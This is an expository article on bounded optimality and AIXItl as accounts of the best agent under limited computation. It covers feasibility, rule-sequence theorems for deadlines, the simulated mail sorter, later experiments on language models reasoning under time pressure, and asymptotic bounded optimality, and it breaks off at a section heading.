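# Bounded optimality and AIXItl: two accounts of the best agent with limited computation

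## Agents whose thinking takes time

Bounded optimality and AIXItl are two mathematical accounts of the best agent possible with limited computation. An agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a robot or a person. Economists and philosophers have mostly described the ideal agent by its choices and left out the work of arriving at them, which both accounts include. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) calls an agent bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and derives AIXItl from it. At every step, AIXItl runs all programs below a certain length and running time and follows the one for which the highest expected reward can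 be justified.

### A chess program that runs out of time

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the problem with tournament chess, where each player has a fixed allowance of thinking time and loses if it runs out, however good the position. A program could follow every line of play to the end of the game before each move, then pick the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Because chess is finite, this method finds the best move, but by Russell and Subramanian's figure it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. The program would then lose on time without having made a bad move.

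Russell and Subramanian divide time into steps and describe an agent's behaviour by its *agent function*, which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its action at the current step. That action may be empty. For example, a chess player who thinks for a minute and then moves a knight takes the empty action for many steps before making the move. The *agent program* is the code that produces this behaviour, and the *architecture*, written M, is the fixed machine that runs the code. At each step the architecture gives the program the current percept (what the agent perceives at that step), executes a finite number of instructions, stores the program's new internal state and outputs an action. If the program has not yet reached a decision, the action is usually empty.

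The same program has a different agent function on a faster machine because its moves come sooner. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function *feasible* on a machine M if some program on M produces it on time. Every program on M produces some agent function, but many agent functions are not feasible on M. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which requires only that the right output eventually appear.

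Comparing agents requires a score. A *utility function* assigns a number to the whole history of the environment, and an environment together with its utility function makes up a *task environment*. The utility function is the designer's, and the agent need not represent it. Designers seldom know exactly which environment an agent will meet, so they usually measure its *expected utility*, the average of the utilities over all possible environments, each weighted by its probability. For the chess program, the environments are games against a population of grandmasters and the utility is points. If the program would win against one opponent and draw against another, and the two are equally likely, its expected utility is three quarters of a point.

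The rule "always play the best move" is ambiguous when thinking takes time. Read as an agent function, it means playing the best move within the time allowed. The exhaustive search program computes the best move but produces a different agent function, in which the agent does nothing at almost every step and acts the same whether or not it perceives that its time has run out.

### Four standards of rationality

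Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that a designer of agents might aim for. The oldest is *perfect rationality*. A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. It need not be omniscient, because the expectation is taken over its own uncertainty. The definition picks out the best of all agent functions without considering whether the machine M can implement it. In any environment of interest, the next percept arrives before a real machine has worked out the best response to the last one, so the ideal agent function is not feasible. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, observes that nobody can maximise utility even on a chessboard, which is a tiny, fully visible piece of the world with known rules.

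*Calculative rationality* is a weaker standard. The agent must eventually return what would have been the rational choice when it began to deliberate. Some programs meet this standard, including the exhaustive chess player, but it sets no limit on how long the agent may take. *Computational Limits*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, notes that there may be little use in spending ten minutes to find out what was best ten minutes ago.

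Much of early artificial intelligence research nevertheless aimed at this standard. Researchers designed a program that was correct in principle and then looked for ways to speed it up. Russell and Subramanian grant that this was probably a sensible order of work in the field's first years. They doubt that it leads to good agents, because a design that would be ideal on an infinitely fast machine may be a poor starting point for a slow one, but they acknowledge that they have not proved this. In 1987, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman proposed keeping the standard but restricting agents to environments simple enough for them to find the correct answer in time, which excludes most problems.

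A more natural repair is to weigh the benefit of further thinking against the time it takes. *Metalevel rationality* requires the agent to carry out the best combination of computations and final action for each decision. The same textbook illustrates the trade-off with an algorithm that always has some answer ready and improves it in jumps, while the loss from waiting grows steadily. In its example, the agent does best to stop after about 2.5 units of time, and beyond 4.3 units it would have done better to act on its first guess.

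An agent that is still deliberating does not have that graph. It has to estimate how much a little more thought would help, and making the estimate takes time too. In chess, each computation expands the game tree by looking one move further along some line of play. When every move has a time limit, a metalevel rational player carries out the series of expansions that leads to the best choice among those that finish in time. Russell and Subramanian note that this choice would usually be the move a perfectly rational player makes. Finding the right series is then hardly easier than finding the move, and they say that the metalevel problem is often the harder of the two. Adding a third level to supervise the second would raise the same problem again. Rough versions of metalevel rationality, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, work well in practice, but the standard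 does not explain why one rough version should be better than another.

Russell and Subramanian propose optimising the whole program rather than each decision separately. Under *bounded optimality*, the best program is the one with the highest expected utility of all those the machine can run, taking into account the effects of every delay it causes. That program may still make poor individual moves and poor decisions about what to think about. Russell says in his 2017 account that there is no answer to the question of what an agent ought to do when it cannot calculate what it ought to do. One can only ask how to configure the agent so that it does well on average. This second question must have an answer, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs and at least one of them does as well as any other.

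Concern about limited computation is older than the definition of bounded optimality. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon called for a theory of choice fitted to the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon worked mainly on "satisficing" designs, which deliberate until they find a solution that reaches a preset level and then stop. Russell and Subramanian object that one could calculate the best level for certain problems but could not vary anything else in the design. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which is perfect, from type II, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian read type II as metalevel rationality, while allowing that Good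 may have had whole designs in mind. The phrase "bounded optimality" goes back to Eric Horvitz, who used it in 1987 for the best use of computation under given assumptions about the problems to expect and the resources for reasoning. His workshop paper of that year, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, lists it among the properties that computation with limited resources should have.

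Game theorists had meanwhile begun to study players who choose programs instead of individual actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When players with unlimited computing power play a fixed number of rounds, their only equilibrium strategy is to betray. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a result about bounded optimality, though it doesn't use the term, with memory limited instead of speed.

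### AIXI, the ideal behind AIXItl

Hutter came to the subject from the theory of prediction, and first asked what an agent should do with unlimited computation. He points out that unlimited computation would be enough to solve chess, but not to work out how to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has stated those problems precisely. He proposes AIXI as a precise statement of such problems.

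In Hutter's model, agent and environment take turns. In each *cycle* the agent outputs an action and then receives an input, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over its lifetime. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Reward plays the role that utility plays for Russell and Subramanian, except that the agent receives it as part of the input. Hutter models the agent and environment as two computing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes its responses on the other, which the agent reads. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it, and each has a work tape that the other cannot read.

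An agent could calculate the best action if it knew how its environment responds. Because it does not, it needs a way to weigh the possibilities. Hutter uses the *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, which is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. The prior therefore gives more weight to simpler explanations. An environment with a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 110 bits.

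This works very well for pure prediction. When the data follow a computable rule, the predictor's error at each step can be measured as 1 minus the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Hutter shows that the squares of these errors, summed over an infinite sequence, total at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total never exceeds 347, so the predictor eventually becomes almost certain of every symbol. Hutter also notes that no agent that acts can have a comparable guarantee in general, so the claims for AIXI are weaker.

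*AIXI* is the agent that maximises expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice in cycle *k* of a life of *m* cycles as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *U* is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program *q*. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes one possible course of events and adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly those observations and rewards. Everything before cycle *k* has already happened, so a program that disagrees with the record contributes nothing, and in this way AIXI learns. The square bracket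 holds the reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums look ahead to the end of the agent's life, averaging over what the environment may do and taking the best action at each of the agent's own turns, much as a chess program alternates between its moves and its opponent's.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when environments are weighted by the universal prior. AIXI is optimal in this sense, but it does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

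No computer can run AIXI, because the last sum in its definition ranges over all programs. Some of these loop forever without output, and Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no general method can identify them. A computer can only approximate the sum from below by running more programs for longer. Hutter's 2012 article claimed that this process would converge on AIXI's choices in the limit, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) corrected this. One obstacle is that when two actions are equally good, the estimates of their values keep shifting, and no finite amount of calculation need reveal that they are equal, even though either action would do. For a standard version of AIXI with an endless future, Leike and Hutter proved that no process of successive approximation settles on its actions. They also proved that such a process exists for an agent that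 accepts any action within a small margin of the best, although nobody can tell whether it has run for long enough.

As a further consequence, AIXI cannot appear in any of its own hypotheses, because these are all environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI. Genewein and colleagues count this among the theory's shortcomings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) traces it to the assumption that agent and environment are separate and communicate only through actions and observations. AIXItl is computable, which removes one obstacle to including the agent in its own model of the world, but computability alone does not ensure that the model includes it.

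The chess player lost because its search took place in the same world as the game and used up time there. An account of the best agent with limited computation can set the limit in at least two ways, which differ in whether the computation itself happens in the world. It can let the computation run in the world and score whatever follows, or it can fix an amount of computation in advance and let the agent use it between one event and the next.

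## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

In Russell and Subramanian's model, the machine and its environment advance together, one time step at a time, so the world can change while a program is still working out what to do. From this model they derive which behaviours a machine can produce and which of its programs is best. For one simple class of programs, they also show how to find the best one and prove that no other program in the class does better.

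### How a program becomes behaviour

An environment has a set of possible states and a fixed starting state, *X*(0). Its *transition function*, *f*<sub>e</sub>, takes the current state and the agent's current action and returns the next state. Its *perceptual filter*, *f*<sub>p</sub>, takes the state and returns the percept, which may leave out much of the state. A driver, for example, cannot see round the next corner. Russell and Subramanian assume that time moves in whole steps and that nothing happens by chance, but say their results don't depend much on either assumption.

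The machine has an internal state as well, *I*(*t*), which holds everything the program has stored so far. At each step the architecture M turns the program *l*, this state and the percept into a new internal state and an action. With *O* for the percept and *A* for the action, machine and world form a loop:

$$
\begin{aligned}
O(t) &= f_p(X(t))\\
\langle I(t+1),\, A(t)\rangle &= M(l,\, I(t),\, O(t))\\
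X(t+1) &= f_e(A(t),\, X(t))
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line accounts for delay because it applies at every step, whether or not the program has reached a decision. A program that is still thinking usually outputs the empty action (or repeats its previous one), and the transition function determines what happens next. In tournament chess the state includes the clocks, so an empty action leaves the pieces where they are and brings the player one step closer to losing on time. The model has no separate penalty for thinking, and the program's internal state is not an input to the transition function, so thinking matters only through the actions it produces and the number of steps it takes.

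A slow program may also base its action on what it perceived many steps earlier, and the situation may have changed by the time it acts.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used almost the same loop to test language models. A small model played the video games Frogger and Snake and reasoned in writing before each move. The game advanced whenever the model had written a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it applied a null action if the model had not yet chosen a move. A copy of the model trained on a version of Snake that waited for every move earned an average reward of 0.16 when the game advanced every 200 tokens and 0.02 when it advanced every 50. A copy trained on the version that did not wait earned 0.56 and 0.55 at the same two speeds.

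In the first version, the model received no new state of the game until it had made a move. When the researchers instead gave it each new state in the middle of its reasoning, its reward at 200 tokens rose from 0.56 to 0.94. This change made little difference at 50 tokens, where the reward reached 0.85 only after the researchers also started training with slow games and gradually sped them up.

Russell and Subramanian suspected, but did not prove, that a program designed for an environment that stays fixed while it computes is a poor starting point for one that must act as the environment changes. The experiment supports them, though only for one model and two games. A copy of the model that chose its moves without reasoning did equally well at every speed, but on average it scored lower than the copies that had learned to reason under time pressure.

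Running the loop for every possible sequence of percepts gives the program's agent function, written Agent(*l*, M). In this notation, the agent functions that are feasible on M are

$$
\mathit{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f \mid f = \mathit{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \,\}
$$

where ℒ<sub>M</sub> is the set of all programs that M can run.

Which agent functions are feasible depends on the speed and memory of M, so a faster machine can make more of them feasible. Extra speed doesn't make more functions computable, since any general-purpose computer with enough memory will eventually produce the same outputs as any other.

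### The definition and the case for it

The value of a program is the utility of the history that results when the machine runs it. If *effects*(*f*, *E*) is the history that an agent function *f* generates in an environment *E*, and *U* now stands for the utility function, then

$$
V(l, M, E) = U(\mathit{effects}(\mathit{Agent}(l, M),\, E))
$$

If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will meet, **E** stands for the set of possible environments, and *V*(*l*, M, **E**) is the program's expected utility over that set. A bounded optimal agent runs a program for which this value is as high as possible:

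$$
l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})
$$

Perfect rationality maximises the same measure over all agent functions, so bounded optimality changes only the set over which the designer maximises.

Russell and Subramanian again use chess as an example. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2<sup>26</sup> bits, so it can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. Far fewer of them play legal chess. At least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions, but Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

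Their main argument is that designers control programs, and that an agent's program determines both its actions and its computations. A standard for actions alone, or for the computations behind each decision, may be impossible for any program to meet. A proof that a program is bounded optimal also applies directly to practice, because it covers what a real machine will do, including its delays. A designer may learn little about any existing machine from a proof about an agent with infinite resources.

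Russell and Subramanian expect little disagreement that bounded optimality is desirable. They also propose that artificial intelligence as a whole could usefully be characterised as the study of bounded optimality, but say that this proposal may or may not last.

Russell and Subramanian see a similar change in moral philosophy, where some utilitarians moved from judging single acts to judging general rules for acting. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed how a philosophy department admits doctoral students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating. Russell and Subramanian expect the same of the best programs. Russell observed in 2017 that many researchers had also begun to reinterpret evidence of human irrationality. Given enough assumptions, they can show that a supposed mistake is to be expected from a program well designed for the limits of human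 hardware. The assumptions matter a good deal, because someone who can freely choose the machine and the environment could show very different behaviours to be optimal.

The best program also depends on what the designer can change. On a web page titled *Bounded optimality*, Eric Horvitz separates the parameters a designer can control from the fixed constraints of hardware and software, and says that each set of constraints defines its own class of bounded optimality. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) restates the definition to require that the program beat its rivals "in a given program class". Russell and Subramanian's theorems also concern a narrow class of programs.

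### Three kinds of time pressure

To prove anything about a particular agent, one has to specify its environment, utility function and machine, and then show that some method of construction always yields the best program. Russell and Subramanian compare this with optimal control, the theory of how best to regulate a process such as running a factory. Engineers in that field treat the controller's response as almost instant, whereas Russell and Subramanian are interested in how the controller's computing time relates to the pace of the environment.

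Russell and Subramanian begin with *episodic* environments, in which the agent faces a series of separate decisions. Certain actions end an episode, and the environment then resets to a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The total utility is the sum over all episodes, so a program that does better on single episodes does better overall, and a designer can consider one decision at a time. Their example is a machine that sorts mail. An episode starts when a letter arrives and ends when the machine sends it to a bin.

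An environment is *real-time* if the utility of an action depends on when the agent takes it. The simplest case is a *fixed deadline*. An action that ends the episode has the same utility at any time before the deadline, and no action affects utility after it. Russell and Subramanian place the deadline mainly in the utility function rather than in the environment. They compare it with a starter's pistol, which also goes off at a particular time, but the two differ in the utility of acting before and after the signal.

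With a *fixed time cost*, an action taken at *t*<sub>2</sub> instead of *t*<sub>1</sub> is worth *c*(*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>) less, where *c* is the constant loss of utility per unit of delay. Keeping a taxi waiting is an example. No environment fits this exactly, because utilities have a finite range and the loss cannot keep growing forever, but it is a useful approximation when the delay and *c* are small.

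A *stochastic deadline* is one whose time the agent does not know in advance. The designer has a probability distribution over the possible times and averages the utility over it. Russell and Subramanian assume that the agent receives a warning signal, or *herald*, when the deadline arrives, and can still meet the deadline if it responds immediately. Their theorems do not cover deadlines without a herald, such as the one a researcher faces when deciding whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk a rival publishing first.

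The programs are simple too. Each is a fixed sequence of decision procedures, or *rules*, chosen from a set available to the designer. Each rule recommends an action and has a running time *t*<sub>i</sub> and a quality *q*<sub>i</sub>, which is the expected reward if the agent carried out the recommendation at the start of the episode. The machine runs the rules in order, gives each one the same initial percept, and keeps the recommendation of the highest-quality rule it has completed. It acts on that recommendation when the deadline arrives or when the sequence ends.

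Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three rules. Rule *r*<sub>1</sub> has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, *r*<sub>2</sub> has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and *r*<sub>3</sub> has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

If the deadline is fixed and known, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality among those that finish in time (Theorem 1). This is because a sequence is worth only as much as the best rule it completes, and that rule would finish at least as early on its own. With a deadline of 6 seconds, *r*<sub>2</sub> alone is worth 0.5. If the machine ran *r*<sub>1</sub> first, *r*<sub>2</sub> would finish at 7 seconds, after the deadline, and the program would be worth only 0.2.

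Theorem 2 states that a single rule is also best under a fixed time cost *c*, the one with the highest value of *q*<sub>i</sub> − *ct*<sub>i</sub>. Without a deadline, the machine runs the whole sequence but uses only one recommendation. The other rules add to the time cost without improving the result, so the designer should remove them. At a cost of 0.05 per second, the three example rules are worth 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, and the slowest is best. At 0.12 per second, they are worth −0.04, −0.10 and −0.14, so the fastest loses least. The order reverses at a cost of 0.1 because the quality of each of these rules is exactly 0.1 per second of running time.

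### Sequences for an uncertain deadline

When the deadline is uncertain, an agent can do better by running several rules than by running one. A quick rule gives it something to act on if the deadline comes early, and a slower one may improve on that if there is time. However, running the quick rule first delays the slower one.

Let *T*<sub>i</sub> be the time at which rule number *i* in the sequence finishes, *Q*<sub>i</sub> the best quality among the first *i* rules, and *P*<sub>d</sub>(*t*) the probability that the deadline has come by time *t*. A sequence *s* of *m* rules is then worth

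$$
V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i) \right] Q_i
$$

where the last bracket, for *i* = *m*, is 1 − *P*<sub>d</sub>(*T*<sub>m</sub>). Each bracket is the probability that the deadline falls after one rule finishes and before the next one does. If it comes before any rule has finished, the episode contributes nothing.

Suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, so that *P*<sub>d</sub>(*t*) = *t*/10. If the machine runs all three example rules in order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, and the value is

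$$
(0.7 - 0.2)\times 0.2 + (1 - 0.7)\times 0.5 + (1 - 1)\times 0.7 = 0.25
$$

The last term is zero because the deadline always comes before *r*<sub>3</sub> can finish. The same calculation gives the value of every sequence that runs the rules in rising order of quality:

| Sequence | Rules finish after (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *r*<sub>1</sub> | 2 | 0.16 |
| *r*<sub>2</sub> | 5 | 0.25 |
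| *r*<sub>3</sub> | 7 | 0.21 |
| *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Four sequences tie for the best value. Running *r*<sub>1</sub> before *r*<sub>2</sub> makes no difference on average. It gains 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, which adds 0.10 to the value, but it also delays *r*<sub>2</sub> by 2 seconds, which lowers the value by 0.10. Running *r*<sub>1</sub> first does, however, reduce the share of episodes in which the agent has no recommendation, from half with *r*<sub>2</sub> alone to a fifth. The two programs are still equally good under the definition, which depends only on the average value.

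The best program also changes with the environment. If the deadline can fall at any time between 0 and 20 seconds, *r*<sub>3</sub> alone has the highest value, 0.455. The full sequence of three rules, which tied for the best before, is worth 0.435.

Russell and Subramanian also graph the value of a sequence using its *performance profile*, which shows, for each moment, the quality of the action the agent would take if the deadline came then. The graph is a staircase that never goes down, because the machine keeps its best recommendation so far. When the deadline is uniformly distributed, the value of a sequence is proportional to the area under the staircase up to the last possible deadline. For the three rules in order, the area up to 10 seconds is 5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and dividing by 10 gives the value, 0.25.

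The graph shows why the designer need only consider sequences in rising order of quality. Suppose a rule comes directly after a better one. The machine will never act on the worse rule's recommendation, so removing that rule loses nothing, and every later rule then finishes sooner. The staircase is at least as high everywhere as before. Repeating this step turns any optimal sequence into an optimal one in rising order. With three rules, this reduces the number of possible sequences from 15 to the seven in the table.

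A similar argument removes any rule that comes directly before one that is faster and at least as good. Adding a better rule at the end never does harm, because if the deadline comes before the new rule finishes, the machine still has its earlier recommendation. So some optimal sequence ends with the best rule, even if that rule never has time to finish, as with *r*<sub>3</sub> in the 10-second example.

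With *n* rules there are still 2<sup>n</sup> ways to choose which ones to include, far too many to check when *n* is large. Russell and Subramanian use dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by building up a table of answers to smaller ones. They number the rules in rising order of quality and write *S*(*i*, *t*) for the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule *i* at time *t*. Then

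$$
S(i, t) = \max_{0 \le k < i} \left[\, S(k,\, t - t_i) + (q_i - q_k)\,(1 - P_d(t)) \,\right]
$$

where *k* is the rule that ran just before rule *i*, and *k* = 0, with a quality of zero, means that there was none. Adding rule *i* raises the quality from *q*<sub>k</sub> to *q*<sub>i</sub>, but only if the deadline has not come by time *t*. In the 10-second example, *r*<sub>1</sub> finishes after 2 seconds and is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Following it with *r*<sub>2</sub>, which finishes after 7 seconds, adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and brings the total to 0.25. The best value in the last row of the table is the value of the best program.

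By Theorem 3, the method finds an optimal sequence in time O(*n*<sup>2</sup>*L*), where *L* is the sum of all the running times. The table has *n* rows and about *L* columns, and filling each entry requires comparing up to *n* earlier ones. For 40 rules that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, *L* is 820 and *n*<sup>2</sup>*L* is about 1.3 million, whereas there are more than a trillion possible selections of rules. One drawback is that the table grows with the precision of the clock. A designer who measures time in tenths of a second needs ten times as many columns.

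For certain distributions, the designer does not need the columns for time. If the deadline is uniformly distributed over a period longer than *L*, the chance that it interrupts a given rule is the same whenever the rule starts, and O(*n*<sup>2</sup>) steps are enough (Theorem 4). If the period is shorter than *L*, as in the 10-second example, some rules may have no chance to finish. The designer then does not know which rule should come last, and the number of steps rises to O(*n*<sup>3</sup>) (Theorem 5). O(*n*<sup>2</sup>) steps are also enough for exponential distributions, where the deadline is equally likely to come in the next second however long the agent has already waited (Theorem 6).

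Russell and Subramanian found no earlier treatment of this problem in research on scheduling, which mostly concerned physical jobs whose outputs add up, whereas here only the best finished result counts. Later work studied a closely related problem, the scheduling of *contract algorithms*, whose running time must be set in advance and which may return a meaningless result if stopped early. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* shows how to arrange them in the best order, with or without a probability distribution for the deadline.

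In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) ask what happens if the distribution is wrong. They divide the time available before the interruption by the length of the longest run completed in that time. Some schedules keep this ratio at 4 or below no matter when the interruption comes, and no schedule can guarantee a lower ratio. For any distribution the designer expects, at least one of these safe schedules averages about 2.77 or less if that distribution is correct. For some distributions, no safe schedule can average less than that. Russell and Subramanian's method maximizes only the average under the distribution the designer supplies, so it offers no such guarantee if that distribution is wrong.

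### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter. The machine photographs each letter, reads the zip code and sends the letter to the matching bin. A correctly sorted letter has a utility of 1 and a wrongly sorted one 0. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which is at least as good as missorting it. The next letter's arrival is the deadline. It also serves as the herald, so the machine always clears the current letter in time to avoid a jam.

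The rules were 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for *t* seconds reads a fraction 1 − *e*<sup>−0.9*t*</sup> of the codes correctly, which is 59% for one second, 83% for two and more than 99% for six. They added a rule that takes no time and recommends the reject bin, so the machine always had an action available.

They compared four policies by utility per second, a score that combined accuracy, rejection rate and sorting speed. One policy used the bounded optimal sequence, and another used the best single network. The other two chose a network by rule of thumb. One ran the network whose running time equalled the average time between letters, which they count as finishing in 50% of cases, and the other ran a network that would finish in 90% of cases. All four could fall back on the reject rule.

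The optimal sequence and the best single network each scored highest at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence scored about 7% higher than the network. The 50% policy did about as well as the best single network when letters came every 2 seconds or faster, but far worse when the average gap was more than 5 seconds. The 90% policy did poorly when letters came every 3 seconds or faster, but about as well as the best single network when the gap was more than 4 seconds. Russell and Subramanian attribute this to the accuracy curve, since all networks that run for more than about 6 seconds are almost equally accurate.

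When letters came slowly, the sequence of networks did better because it rejected fewer letters. If the next letter came early and interrupted a longer network, a shorter one had usually already produced a reading. When letters came every 1 to 4 seconds, a few short networks run one after another did better than one longer network.

In a second experiment, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap between letters at 20 seconds but varied how regular the gaps were. As the gaps became less regular, the optimal sequence outperformed the best single network by a wider margin, though the sequence's own performance hardly changed. They infer that an agent in a realistic environment, where demands of many kinds arrive unexpectedly, would benefit from a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

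A gain of 7% is modest, but it requires no additional hardware. A real address-reading system described in 1992 ran a single network on a chip. The simulation assumes a smooth accuracy curve and a known distribution of arrivals, so it is hard to say from it how much such a system would have gained.

### When running times vary

The theorems describe each rule by one running time and one quality, so the value formula can multiply the chance that a rule finishes in time by the quality of its recommendation. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, show that the same kind of multiplication can give a badly wrong value if a procedure takes longer on some cases than on others. Suppose a procedure's answers are worth 0.2 on average and half of them arrive in time. Multiplying gives 0.1. But if the procedure is slowest on the cases where it helps most, the answers that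 arrive in time might be worth 0.05 on average and the late ones 0.35. The true value is then half of 0.05, or 0.025.

They tested this with simulated decisions about laboratory samples. A language model had to accept or reject each sample, and the system automatically rejected the sample if the answer came late, much as the mail sorter falls back on the reject bin. The model had a fast mode and a thinking mode, in which it reasoned before answering. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the thinking mode's on-time answers gained an average of about 0.05 over automatic rejection, while its late answers would have gained about 0.25. The answers with the most reasoning would have gained 0.53, but they all arrived late.

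Multiplying the share of on-time answers by the average value of all answers suggested that the thinking mode would do about as well as the fast mode, but it delivered less than half as much value. When Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the test on 300 new decisions, this estimate again overstated the thinking mode's advantage, but the ranking of the two modes was not replicated.

The definition of bounded optimality still holds, since it takes a program's value to be the utility of what actually happens. The theorems are more limited, because their proofs assume a fixed running time for each rule. A designer whose rules vary in running time would have to know how running time and quality vary together, because the average of each would not be enough.

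The same work also casts doubt on the assumption that the machine is fixed. In another experiment, a single graphics processor ran a language model for several users. As the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 56, the processor's total output tripled, but the share of answers produced with thinking that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The added load in effect gave each user a slower machine, for which the best program may be different.

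## Asymptotic bounded optimality: the best program up to a faster machine

The theorems about rule sequences identify the best program exactly, but only for very simple agents. Russell and Subramanian think that strict bounded optimality will be hard to achieve with a wider range of programs and may be too strong a standard to yield many general results. Strict bounded optimality also ties each result to one machine. For example, with the three example rules and a deadline within 10 seconds, doubling the machine's speed makes *r*<sub>3</sub> alone the best program, just as doubling the range of possible deadlines did.

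Computer scientists have a similar problem with ordinary algorithms and deal with it by ignoring constant factors. In big-O notation, an algorithm is O(*n*<sup>2</sup>) if its running time on inputs of size *n* is at most some constant times *n*<sup>2</sup> once *n* is large enough. A sorting method that takes O(*n* log *n*) steps counts as an improvement on one that takes O(*n*<sup>2</sup>), but making every step twice as fast does not. With logarithms to base 2, *n*<sup>2</sup> is about 100 times *n* log *n* for a thousand items and about 50,000 times for a million. The ratio keeps growing with *n*, so no fixed increase in speed makes up the difference. Results that ignore constants hold on many computers, and researchers can use them to analyse algorithms built from other algorithms.

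Russell and Subramanian wanted the same advantages for agents. They call a program *asymptotically bounded optimal* (ABO) if, on a machine that is faster or larger by a constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine.

### The worst case and the average case

A program *l* is worst-case ABO on a machine M, in a class of environments **E**, if

$$
\exists k, n_0 \;\; \forall l', n \quad n > n_0 \Rightarrow V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})
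$$

Here *l′* is a rival program, *n* is the complexity of an environment, and *V*\* is the lowest value a program achieves in any environment of that complexity. *k*M is a version of M that is *k* times faster or, when memory is the scarce resource, has *k* times as much memory. The formula requires a factor *k* and a threshold *n*<sub>0</sub> such that, at every complexity above *n*<sub>0</sub>, the program's worst result on *k*M is at least as good as any rival's worst result on M.

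The order of the symbols matters because it requires the same *k* to work against every rival and at every level of complexity above the threshold. If *k* could grow with *n*, a program that fell further behind as problems got harder would still qualify. The program's worst result and its rival's may come from different environments, so an ABO program can still lose to a rival in some environments.

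The average-case definition is shorter:

$$
\exists k \;\; \forall l' \quad V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l', M, \mathbf{E})
$$

This definition compares expected values over the whole class of environments and needs no measure of complexity. If *k* = 1, it reduces to bounded optimality, so every bounded optimal program is also average-case ABO. Russell and Subramanian work with the worst-case definition and say that the average-case results are almost identical.

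The classical optimality of algorithms is a special case of ABO. Suppose a program receives a problem as its first percept, scores nothing for a wrong answer, and scores a positive amount for a correct one that falls as the running time rises. A machine *k* times faster divides the running time by *k*. A correct program's worst score on the faster machine is therefore at least as high as a rival's worst score on M exactly when its longest running time is at most *k* times the rival's. Classical complexity theory uses the same condition to define an optimal algorithm. By Theorem 8, a program is classically optimal for a problem if and only if it is worst-case ABO, with respect to speed, in the corresponding task environments.

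### A faster machine instead of more time

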